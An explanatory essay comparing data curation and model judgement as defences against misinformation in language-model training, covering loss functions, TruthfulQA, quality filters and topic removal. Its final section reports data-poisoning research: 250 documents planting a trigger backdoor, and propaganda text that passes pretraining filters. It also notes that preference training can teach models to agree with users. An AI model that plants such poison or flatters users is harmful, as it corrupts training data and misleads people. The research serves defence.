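# Curated training data or a discerning learner: what should protect an AI from absorbing misinformation

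## How a language model takes in claims, and the two safeguards

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Nearly all of a model's information about the world comes from its corpus, the text its developers train it on. The corpora of the largest models contain trillions of words from web pages, books, articles and code. A corpus of that size is bound to contain misinformation, meaning false or misleading claims presented as true, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

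Developers can protect a model from those claims in two ways, curation and judgement. Curation means choosing, filtering, weighting or rewriting the text before the model trains on it. Judgement is the model's ability to give true claims more credence than false ones, during training or afterwards. Developers can use both, so the dispute is over where the effort should go and which safeguard people should count on when the other fails.

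### Learning by prediction

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) calls this task "next-word prediction" and describes it as common to all these systems, whatever their design. In each training step, the model computes these probabilities, and the training program checks which token actually came next in the document and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times.

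The quantity that all this nudging pushes down is the loss. *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on factual errors, gives the standard form, which in plain notation is

loss = − Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), averaged over the documents in the corpus.

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and P is the probability the model assigned to it. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a token with probability near 0 adds a great deal. The formula has no term for whether the sentence is true.

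Suppose the words "Apples picked at a full moon keep for" occur 100 times in a corpus. In 90 places the next word is "years", because people are repeating a legend, and in 10 it is "weeks", because the writers have stored apples. Let q be the probability the model gives to "years", with the rest on "weeks". The average loss on that word is −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q), which has a minimum of about 0.33 at q = 0.9. A model that put 90% on the correct word, "weeks", would have a loss of about 2.08, more than six times as much, and training would shift its probability back toward "years".

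The toy case leaves out context. The probability of the next word depends on everything earlier in the document, so the same model can continue with "years" on a page of country lore and with "weeks" in a fruit grower's manual. A low loss requires the model to track who writes what, but doesn't directly require it to determine who is right.

### The stages of training

Pretraining, the stage just described, is the first and largest. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers may then do continued pretraining, which applies the same objective to further text to update the model or deepen its knowledge of a field such as medicine. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, chosen set of texts or examples, often questions paired with good answers. The loss usually stays the same, but the model learns to imitate different writers.

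In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating examples. A scorer grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a person, a second model that predicts people's preferences, or a program that checks the result of a calculation. When the grades are based on people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Post-training refers to the stages that turn a base model into an assistant.

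Most of a model's knowledge seems to come from pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base model with the RLHF version on multiple-choice exam questions and found that they did equally well on average. But OpenAI also reported that post-training improved the model's scores on measures of factuality. Both findings make sense if post-training mainly changes which of its learned claims a model states.

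Whether that change favours the truth depends on what the scorer rewards. *Factuality of Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), traces some errors to human annotators who gave higher marks to answers they liked than to accurate ones, which teaches a model to agree with its user.

### Three senses of absorbing a claim

A model absorbs a claim when reading it leads the model to state it, rely on it in reasoning, or act on it. The apple legend can illustrate all three.

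Stating the claim is the simplest case. Someone asks how long apples picked at a full moon will keep, and the model answers "years". The model can also reason from the claim. Suppose a user wants a provisions list for a two-year voyage and never mentions the legend, and the model lists full-moon apples as the fresh fruit for the second year. The claim is now a hidden premise, and a reader who checks only the model's statements about apples could miss it. To act on the claim, a model needs some power over the world. For example, a model that manages an orchard's schedule might move the harvest to the night of the full moon.

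A model's stated answers can differ from its decisions. It may recite the legend because the conversation is about folklore, and still plan the voyage sensibly. Conversely, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes test settings in which direct questions, with no documents to consult, confirmed that models had the relevant facts, but the models took an inference shortcut that ignored them. So a correct answer to a direct question is weak evidence of how the model will use that fact later. This gap matters most for systems that act, and it makes it harder to check whether a model has absorbed a planted falsehood.

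### Copied errors and invented ones

Some false answers are hallucinations, which here means errors the model invents rather than misinformation it absorbs from a source. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open-source model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Presumably it had not learned these dates from a web page. It had no fact to draw on and produced answers in the right form instead.

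Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" for any plausible falsehood, while Wang and colleagues use it for text that isn't grounded in the source at hand, even if it happens to be accurate. The second sense is more useful for comparing safeguards, because copied errors and invented ones need different remedies.

Kalai and colleagues show why cleaning the corpus can't stop a model from making up facts. They assume a corpus with no errors and compare writing valid statements with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. They prove that a base model's rate of erroneous output is at least roughly twice its error rate on the sorting task. The proof requires that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text reasonably well, which training for low loss tends to bring about, and that false statements far outnumber true ones. When facts follow no pattern, the model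 can't sort statements about them reliably, so it also makes errors when writing them. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

A model could avoid this by answering "I don't know". But most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for that answer, so tuning a model for higher scores encourages it to guess. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) also describes a snowball effect, in which one invented error can lead to more because the model builds each new token on its own earlier mistakes.

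Kalai and colleagues discuss copied errors much more briefly in the same paper, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out". Large corpora contain many factual errors, and base models may replicate them. They consider this mechanism too obvious to need a theorem, and add that post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### TruthfulQA and its afterlife

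*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known attempt to measure copied errors, contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack or what happens if you smash a mirror. Lin, Hilton and Evans use the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model is likely to give because people write them so often. They distinguish these from failures of learning, such as when GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, answered 14812 for 1241 × 123. More training on more text should fix the multiplication errors, but it should also make a model better at imitating people and so more likely to produce imitative falsehoods.

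The results fitted that expectation. The best model and prompt gave true answers to 58% of the questions, while a human participant with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of 250. Within a family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. The smallest GPT-3 model gave true answers 37% of the time and the largest 20%. On the mirror question, the smallest model's answer was a harmless remark about what mirrors are, and the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues then changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. The larger models did better on these controls, so odd phrasing probably did not cause their errors on the original questions.

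The bigger model was wrong more often partly because it said more. The scoring counted "no comment" and irrelevant remarks as true, and small models produced many of those. When only answers that were both true and informative counted, the smallest GPT-3 scored 14% and the largest 18%. But larger models also did worse on the multiple-choice version, where non-answers weren't possible, and *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a later paper on tasks where bigger models do worse, classified TruthfulQA under "unwanted imitation".

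The trend did not last. Models released soon after the benchmark, with fine-tuning on human preferences, more heavily filtered corpora or access to a web browser, scored better, and at the largest sizes scores rose with size again. Other tasks on which larger models had done worse showed a similar pattern. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) retested eleven of these tasks, not including TruthfulQA, on larger models and found that performance on six fell with size and then recovered.

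In a January 2025 post, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark's creators reported that the old pattern no longer held, even for base models. They judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tried, was probably close to human level. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, and they took this as a sign that post-training accounts for much of chat models' performance on the benchmark. But post-training can also reduce accuracy. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) measured models before and after preference training and found that accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped by 25% on average.

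It is unclear how much the high scores prove. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The benchmark's developers replaced it with a version that offers one true and one false answer, and found that models scored much the same on both. But the true answers in the new version can also be guessed without the question at better than chance. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a basic classifier on only six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations, and it picked out the true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. According to the paper's project page, a quarter of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones.

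The progress may still be real. When Namjoo and colleagues cut the set down to 476 pairs with almost no leakage, the ranking of the 14 open models they compared stayed largely the same. I would worry more about coverage when relying on these scores, because the rebuttals to famous myths are also famous, and a model can learn both from the web.

A false claim that nobody has rebutted is a harder case. TruthfulQA provides little evidence about such claims, because each of its questions comes with a source that supports the true answer.

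### Where each safeguard acts

Suppose a crawler copies a web page that contains the apple legend. Before the model trains on the page, a filter may drop it as unreliable, a weighting rule may show the model the grower's manual several times and the legend once, or a rewriting step may correct the claim. Nobody can do this curation by hand for trillions of tokens, as Wang and colleagues point out, so developers automate it. Once the model has trained on the page, curation can no longer keep the claim out of that model, though a well-chosen fine-tuning set may still counteract it.

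A model's judgement can act as soon as it trains on the page. If the model has already learned a good deal about fruit and decay, it may learn little more from the page than that some people tell this story. Its judgement can act again months later, when a user asks about apples and the model weighs the legend against what else it has learned. If the model searches the web before answering, it can also judge pages that the curators of its training data never saw.

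Curation relies on the people and tools that prepare the text to recognise false claims, while discernment relies on the model that learns from it. The two safeguards overlap in places. An automatic filter applies the judgement of a person or another model, and a set of fine-tuning examples that rewards careful answers is curated data meant to improve the model's judgement.

### The two arguments

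The case for putting curation first runs like this:

1. Models reproduce what they read, so a false claim in the corpus makes a model more likely to state it, reason from it or act on it.
2. Developers can find false text and remove it at acceptable cost.
3. What a model loses by never reading the removed text is worth giving up for the protection.

If all of these hold, the sensible place to stop misinformation is before training, and judgement is a backstop for whatever slips through.

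The case for putting judgement first starts from the leaks:

1. No filter catches everything, and sources that people rightly trust still make mistakes.
2. A capable learner can tell true claims from false ones. It can ask how well a claim fits with everything else it has learned, how reliable the source has been, and whether the claim survives an external check, such as a proof checker, a program run or an experiment.
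3. This ability grows with capability.

On this view, every model will eventually encounter falsehoods, so developers should build a learner that can handle them. Curation at best gives that learner an easier start.

Some of these premises are compatible. A filter can be cheap to run and effective but still miss some false claims, and the question is then how much damage those claims do. The premises about the learner conflict more sharply. If models reproduce the majority view in their corpus, as in the toy calculation with the apples, then checking how well a claim fits with others and where it comes from won't protect them, because they learn to judge both from the same text. Curators face a similar problem, since a filter for false claims needs a person or system that can already identify them. The premise that judgement grows with capability is partly a forecast, so it could be right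 about systems a few years from now and still be poor guidance for a developer choosing a corpus today.

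## What counts as a good corpus, and the case for curating it

To curate a corpus, developers need a way to tell good pages from bad ones. They usually call what they want "quality", a word that covers at least four properties. A page is true if its claims are correct. It has authority if it comes from a source that people have reason to trust, such as a medical journal or a national statistics office. It has educational style if it explains its subject clearly and in a sensible order. It is useful for benchmarks if training on it raises a model's scores on the standard tests for comparing models.

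A good current textbook has all four, so it's easy to treat them as one thing. But any two can come apart:

| Text | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A rude, misspelled forum post by an orchard worker who says full-moon apples rot like any others | Truth | Authority |
| A very clear chapter from a 1970s textbook that blames stomach ulcers on stress | Educational style | Truth |
| A small town's correct bus timetable | Truth | Usefulness for benchmarks |
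| A tax statute | Authority | Educational style |
| An anonymous student's exam notes | Usefulness for benchmarks | Authority |
| A bare list of countries and their capitals | Usefulness for benchmarks | Educational style |

Only truth bears directly on misinformation, so a developer who filters for one of the other properties is assuming that it usually goes with truth. The ulcer chapter would probably pass most of the filters now in use, and the forum post would fail them.

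### How developers choose text

The simplest method is a list of sources to accept or reject. FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens of web text, starts with a list of banned web addresses. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), that list removes adult content, and later steps keep pages in English and drop repetitive text and near-duplicates. None of these steps checks whether the text is true.

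A list selects for authority only if its compilers judge sources by reliability, and they often judge by something else. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil model whose developers at first reviewed how each dataset had come about. For their new corpus, they replaced those reviews with a single rule that admits any dataset with an open licence on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. They no longer consider how the publisher obtained or generated the text. Such a rule settles a legal question but doesn't select for any of the four properties.

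Lists don't scale well to billions of pages, so most developers use a classifier. They collect examples of the text they want, train a small model to tell those examples from ordinary web pages, score every page in the crawl, and keep the pages above a threshold. GPT-3's developers did this in 2020 with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Wang and colleagues recount that the developers kept only the small part of the archive that resembled high-quality reference texts. Such a classifier responds to wording, so if the reference texts come from respected sources, it picks out pages that sound like those sources.

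FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, was selected using grades instead of a reference set. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how the developers asked Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, to grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. They trained a much smaller classifier on those grades and ran it over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of processor time. They kept the pages that scored at least 3, which total 1.3 trillion tokens. The filter selects for educational style, and the developers judged the result by benchmark scores. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored much higher than models trained on other open web corpora on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and on two tests of school science.

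In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how much such a grade depends on presentation. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to change the presentation but not the information. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two classifiers' averages rose by more. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the rewritten pages met a threshold of 3 even though their originals had scored 2 or lower.

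The rewriting model may have fixed some errors, but it's hard to see how that could explain a rise in all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested. Part of the problem lies in the original grades. On 100 pages they picked from those whose scores had changed most, human raters' grades averaged 0.77 points below the language model's. The researchers also point out that someone who wants a false claim in the training data can write it up as an encyclopedia entry.

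DataComp-LM, a 2024 project that set up a controlled competition between filters, produced another widely used corpus, DCLM-Baseline. Its pipeline has three stages, which *OPEN-1B* (2026) summarises as simple rules about the form of the text, removal of duplicates, and a fast word-based quality classifier. Many newer projects build on these corpora without filtering them again for quality. The OPEN-1B developers drew about 80% of their 450 billion tokens from the web, through DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, and relied on the quality filters already applied. *EngGPT2* (2026) also describes relying on the original dataset creators for quality filtering. One team's grading instructions from 2024 therefore still affect which pages are used to train models in 2026.

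Teams that do their own filtering mostly list similar steps. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, lists quality filtering, duplicate removal, a chosen balance of subjects, and a difficulty score that sets the order of the material. *IMU-1* (2026) comes closer to mentioning truth, because its developers used a language model to find passages with verifiable factual claims, then trained a classifier to find more. But they wanted passages suited to BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, so a passage qualified if its claims could be checked, even if nobody had checked them.

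Developers can change how often a model sees a page instead of cutting it. Wang and colleagues say the developers of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, repeated documents from the most reliable sources, which selects for authority. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a late training stage with extra academic and encyclopedic text alongside the best-scoring web pages. Its successor, *Olmo 3* (2025), reports that showing higher-scoring pages more often gave better results than cutting pages below a single threshold and treating the rest alike, at every rate of repetition the developers tried. Weighting pages this way also keeps more of the forum posts.

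A more drastic method is to generate the corpus with a language model. For phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model from 2023, the developers generated "textbook-like" data rich in common-sense reasoning and general knowledge. This guarantees an educational style, but the text can be no more accurate than the model that wrote it.

Only claim-by-claim checking tests directly whether text is true. An automatic fact-checker splits a document into single claims, looks up evidence for each one in Wikipedia or through a web search, and labels it true or false. A curator can then delete the claims labelled false and keep the rest of the page. The number of look-ups and the limited accuracy of checkers make this hard to do for a whole corpus. At ten claims a page, a corpus of 300 million pages would need three billion look-ups. Wang and colleagues report that the best checker they knew of, GPT-4 with Google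 search, reached an F1 score of only 0.63 at spotting false claims. F1 combines the share of flagged claims that are false with the share of false claims that the checker flags, and a perfect checker scores 1. That result is from 2023, and current models would probably do better.

Even with a perfect look-up, the curator would learn only whether a claim agrees with the sources consulted, so the check would be wrong wherever those sources are wrong.

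### Does filtering make models more accurate?

Few studies filter pretraining text for truth, and most judge their filters by benchmark scores. *TBDFiltering* (2026), a typical example, trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 from scratch on 172 billion tokens and found that models trained on its filtered web text scored higher on eight common tests than models trained on a random sample of the same text. This is good evidence that filtering helps a model of a given size learn useful things. However, a test of school science rewards only some true beliefs and rarely covers the claims that people get wrong.

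The nearest thing to a truth filter for pretraining comes from Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*, who scored pages separately for factual accuracy, engagement, teaching structure and suitability for different ages. They showed pairs of short excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, and asked which was better on one criterion at a time. For accuracy, the instructions covered correctness, precision, internal consistency and the absence of unsupported claims. They then trained a smaller model to give each text a score s, such that

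P(the judge prefers text j to text i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sⱼ − sᵢ)).

Under this formula, a text with a one-point lead should win about 73% of the time. On pairs the smaller model had not seen, its higher-scored text matched GPT-4.1-mini's choice more than 86% of the time on every criterion. GPT-4.1-mini saw only the excerpts, so the scores reflect that model's judgments of plausibility. Garrod and colleagues also scored teaching materials from outside the corpus and found that the accuracy scores for preschool texts fell into two clusters. They suspect that the lower cluster contains fairy tales.

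The six new scores correlated only weakly with FineWeb-Edu's educational grade. The highest correlation was 0.326, where 1 is a perfect correlation. All the pages had already passed the FineWeb-Edu filter, and this narrow range of grades lowers the correlation. Still, among pages that pass the filter, the grade provides little information about accuracy as GPT-4.1-mini judges it.

To test whether the new scores could be used to select better training data, Garrod and colleagues kept only the pages above the median for accuracy, engagement and structure, which were 16% of the 322 million they had scored. They then trained billion-parameter models that differed only in their web text. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 38.1% with ordinary FineWeb-Edu and 39.0% with the filtered pages. It was 39.6% with an accidental variant of the filter that had a stricter threshold for teaching structure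 and a looser one for accuracy.

Each of these results comes from a single training run, so the differences may be partly noise. If anything, they suggest that a benchmark average can rise while the standard of accuracy falls. Scores on MMLU, the broadest knowledge test of the nine, barely moved. Because the filter combined three criteria, the experiment can't isolate the effect of accuracy. None of the nine tests measures whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, as TruthfulQA does.

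*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests truth more directly, at the fine-tuning stage. It starts with human-written and model-written documents about a set of people or things, removes incorrect claims with several different filters, merges what is left, and measures how often models trained on the result hallucinate. Its subtitle gives the finding that "Models' Internal Beliefs Can Improve Factuality", which weakens the case for curation as a substitute for the model's own judgement. The same approach may not work on the trillions of tokens in a pretraining corpus.

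The second premise of the case for curation is that developers can find and remove false text without unacceptable drawbacks. This premise is weaker than the popularity of filtering suggests. Developers can easily remove text that is badly written, repetitive or unlike a textbook.

### What the filters throw away

Standard filters discard most web text. FineWeb-Edu leaves out more than 90% of FineWeb, which had already been cleaned. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) filtered a sample of Common Crawl. The English-language filter alone left 28.2% of the tokens, and the full DCLM-Baseline pipeline left 2.1%.

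The losses are uneven. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that the usual FineWeb-Edu thresholds heavily favour some subjects, and that science is among the best-scoring. Smaller languages have much less text to lose. The Tamil project's 1.35 billion training tokens of romanised Tamil included about 20 million tokens of human-written text in the mix of Tamil and English that people type in Latin letters. The rest was machine translation and conversations written by another model.

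Mohri and colleagues tested whether the discarded text had any value. They trained many models on raw Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, and recorded the best result from each dataset, however much computing it took. With a pool of 670 million tokens, the smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions, but models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered pool if they trained for long enough. Larger models even gained from extra documents with their words shuffled into random order, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together.

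Mohri and colleagues measured loss on three other corpora, all clean or educational, so training on the raw web gave better results on tests that might have been expected to favour filtered text. This took enormous amounts of computing. For the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that dropping the filter would start to help at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training run to date. Until then, they expect filtering to remain important for developers with limited computing power.

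Mohri and colleagues accept that a lower loss doesn't mean truer answers. They expect a model to learn the wrong capital if it reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough, but they argue that such text is rare. To check this, they took MMLU questions in four subjects, searched Common Crawl for documents with matching keywords, and used GPT-5 mini to judge whether each document supported or refuted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 refuted it. In medical genetics, the averages were 2.80 and 0.23, and in world religions, no document refuted the correct answer.

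This is reassuring about textbook facts but much less so about misinformation, because few people have a reason to spread falsehoods about medical genetics exam questions. A count for vaccines, elections or miracle diets could look very different. Mohri and colleagues also describe their study of factuality as brief and initial.

### Learning from bad text

Another possible drawback of curation is that a model may need to read some bad text to recognise it later. A model that has never read the full-moon legend has no record of it as a legend when a user repeats it. A crude filter that drops every page mentioning the legend will also drop the pages that debunk it.

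The best evidence for this idea comes from research on toxic language, meaning insulting or hateful text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. As the toxic share rose from 0% to 25%, the models became better at detecting toxic text. Probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, also separated toxic from harmless text more accurately.

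Without further treatment, the models trained on 4chan text were also more toxic. On one test, output toxicity averaged 49.5 out of 100 for the model with 10% toxic text in its training data, against 41.4 for the clean model. Li and colleagues then applied steering, a method that shifts a model's internal activity away from a chosen concept while it writes. Weak steering lowered the clean model's score to 36.3 and the 10% model's to 16.3, with hardly any loss of general ability in either. They argue that a model trained on plenty of toxic examples represents toxicity more distinctly, so steering can suppress it without disturbing much else. The advantage shrank when the toxic share rose above 10%.

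An earlier experiment makes the drawback of clean data look smaller. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), filtering out about 9% of a large corpus as toxic lowered a summary score for recognising toxicity by only 1.0, and the score for producing toxic text by 18.1. The filter looks worthwhile for a developer who wants a polite model and doesn't plan to steer it.

Neither experiment tests false claims, which are only partly comparable to toxicity. A model can learn to spot abuse from examples because it is visible in the wording. But a well-written false sentence looks just like a true one, so a model that reads thousands of unlabelled falsehoods may absorb them without learning to spot them. Text that explains who believed a claim and why it failed seems more promising. This would be a reason to keep debunking articles, court records and histories of medicine, but it does little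 to justify keeping the original hoaxes.

### Removing a whole topic

The clearest evidence that curation can control what a model learns comes from an experiment on dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to train models that had little knowledge of biology relevant to weapons and would not gain it even after someone downloaded and retrained them. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list. A strict version removed all of these, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A looser version, which they used for the last stage of training, passed the flagged documents to a classifier that reinstated roughly half. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

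They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject that didn't list possible answers, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge. They also resisted relearning the subject through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers. Safeguards added after pretraining failed much sooner.

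This partly supports the first premise of the case for curation, that a model can't easily state what it never read. But the protection covered only what the models recalled from training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it and answered well. A model could presumably pick up a false claim from a search result in the same way, and if it had no knowledge of the subject, it would have nothing to check the claim against.

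Topic removal doesn't select for any of the four kinds of quality, because it removes true and false pages alike. It would be a poor defence against health misinformation. A model trained without medical text would lack information about vaccines as well as vaccine hoaxes, and Kalai and colleagues' result suggests that it would sometimes make up answers to medical questions.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers so that the content was wrong, and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the documents gave the models enough of a feel for the field to guess well, and that the errors, which were generated separately for each document,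 were not consistent with one another.

O'Brien and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the finding that toxic data can make a model easier to control. To reconcile the two, they hypothesise from a handful of experiments that filtering affects knowledge and propensities differently. Knowledge is precise and comes from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes it. Propensities, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, don't depend on precise information, and a model may need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

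Their distinction between knowledge and propensities applies to misinformation. A particular false claim, such as a fake cure backed by an invented trial, resembles knowledge, so a curator can probably keep it out by finding and removing every page that makes it. A tendency to believe confident prose is closer to a propensity, and deleting known hoaxes may do nothing to correct it.

### Who decides what is authoritative

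Because checking every claim takes so much work, curators who care about accuracy usually rely on authority, and then have to decide which authorities to trust. In *Why the ‘Wisdom of the Crowd’ Can’t Make Generative AI Safe*, Kane and McCoole (2023) argue for trained journalists. They wrote the article for NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability data about news, and it ends by inviting readers to contact the company about its AI products.

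Their argument still has some force. Ordinary people can judge an answer about how to scramble an egg, but on contested news they tend to reward what fits their politics. The contractors who grade chatbot answers are often poorly paid, overworked and untrained in assessing news. NewsGuard's analysts instead apply nine published criteria to each source. Kane and McCoole cite research in which fewer than 20% of the public correctly identified a false claim in the news. Their argument also fits the finding in Wang and colleagues' survey that human graders give higher marks to answers they like.

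There is less evidence that NewsGuard's data makes a model more truthful. Kane and McCoole mention audits in which NewsGuard analysts prompted chatbots to repeat 100 false stories. ChatGPT repeated 80 of them in January 2023, and a version using the newer GPT-4 repeated all 100 that March. These old results show a problem, but not that expert ratings would fix it. The article's evidence that they would is a journalist's favourable impression of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which used NewsGuard data. A controlled comparison would train the same model with and without the ratings.

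Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026), in *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, also propose giving authoritative sources more weight on sensitive topics. They suggest reducing the weight of medical pages that rely on rarely cited journals and checking content against specialist fact-checkers, such as AfricaCheck for claims about sub-Saharan Africa. They urge more caution with political speech. They also describe a weakness, which they call a data void, in any system that judges sources by reputation. When hardly anyone has written about a subject, a hostile group can build a respectable-looking site and become the leading source on it.

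The usual objection to these schemes is that authority is only a proxy for truth. A rating describes a source's average record, but a model learns individual claims. Even good newspapers print some false claims, and much of what bad ones print is true, including the football scores. If several developers buy the same ratings, any mistake in them affects all of their models. NewsGuard's other product, a catalogue of more than 1,400 false stories, avoids part of this objection because it lists individual claims. But it can cover only the stories its analysts have found, and someone still has to decide that each is false.

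Sometimes the authorities turn out to be wrong. For most of the twentieth century, doctors attributed stomach ulcers mainly to stress and excess acid. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported that a bacterium might be responsible. An American consensus panel recommended antibiotics in 1994, and Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005. In March 2020, the World Health Organization told the public that Covid-19 was not airborne, and in 2021 it revised its guidance to include spread through the air.

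Most of the other medical claims that experts rejected in those years were wrong, so a filter that follows expert opinion will remove far more falsehood than truth. These cases therefore don't show that a curator would do better to trust the crowd. How much truth a filter removes depends a good deal on its method. A list of respected journals would have let Marshall and Warren's work through in 1984, because they published in *The Lancet*, but a checker that compared each claim with the textbooks of the day would have deleted it as false.

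## How little false text is enough to change a model

Even a good filter lets some false text through, so developers need to know how much of it a model can train on without harm. Suppose 10,000 documents in a corpus of 10 billion make false claims about one medicine. A filter that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would remove 9,900 false documents and leave 100. It would also remove about 100 million sound documents, roughly 10,000 for each false one it catches.

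The sound text lost is only 1% of the corpus, far less than ordinary quality filters discard, but the losses would probably be uneven. As with the full-moon legend, a crude filter may drop the rebuttals along with the claim, so it could remove most of the good pages on that medicine.

If one group wrote most of the false pages in the same polished style, the filter could miss nearly all of them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated planting short passages in web pages and ran the pages through the filters behind a public corpus, Dolma 3. The filters kept 5.5% of the pages with planted text and 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their ordinary text, which was no significant difference. They removed planted text mainly by removing whole pages for reasons unrelated to it.

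### A fixed number or a fixed share

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to change a model's behavior. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and to write normally otherwise.

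Adding 250 documents to the training data was enough to plant a trigger in models of every size tested, though 100 was too few. The number didn't rise with model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to whether a trigger worked.

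If false beliefs took hold in the same way, filters would need to be extremely thorough. The 99% filter leaves 100 documents, which was too few to change the model, but a 97% filter would leave 300, which is more than was needed. As corpora grow, a filter with the same miss rate also lets more false documents through.

However, Souly and colleagues planted a triggered behaviour rather than a belief, and that probably matters a great deal. Training pushes a model toward whatever usually follows a given context, as in the toy calculation with the apples. The trigger phrase appears only in poisoned documents and is always followed by gibberish, so another billion clean pages don't change what comes after it. With a false claim about a medicine, every page that gives the true claim pushes the model the other way. This is an inference from how the loss works, and Souly and colleagues didn't test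 it, though they say the number of documents needed may differ for other behaviours.

Graf and colleagues' second experiment gives it some support. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch and planted a preference that needed no trigger, such as favouring Airbus over Boeing or the reverse. The planted text made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. They measured whether the model gave higher probability to new sentences praising the favoured company than to the same sentences with the names swapped.

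The preference shifted clearly, and at the higher doses it shifted about as much in small models as in large ones. The largest model read 20 times as much text as the smallest, so at the same dose it also read 20 times as much planted text. If only the number of planted passages mattered, the largest model should have shifted more. But the smaller models may have already shifted about as far as they could, so this result is only suggestive.

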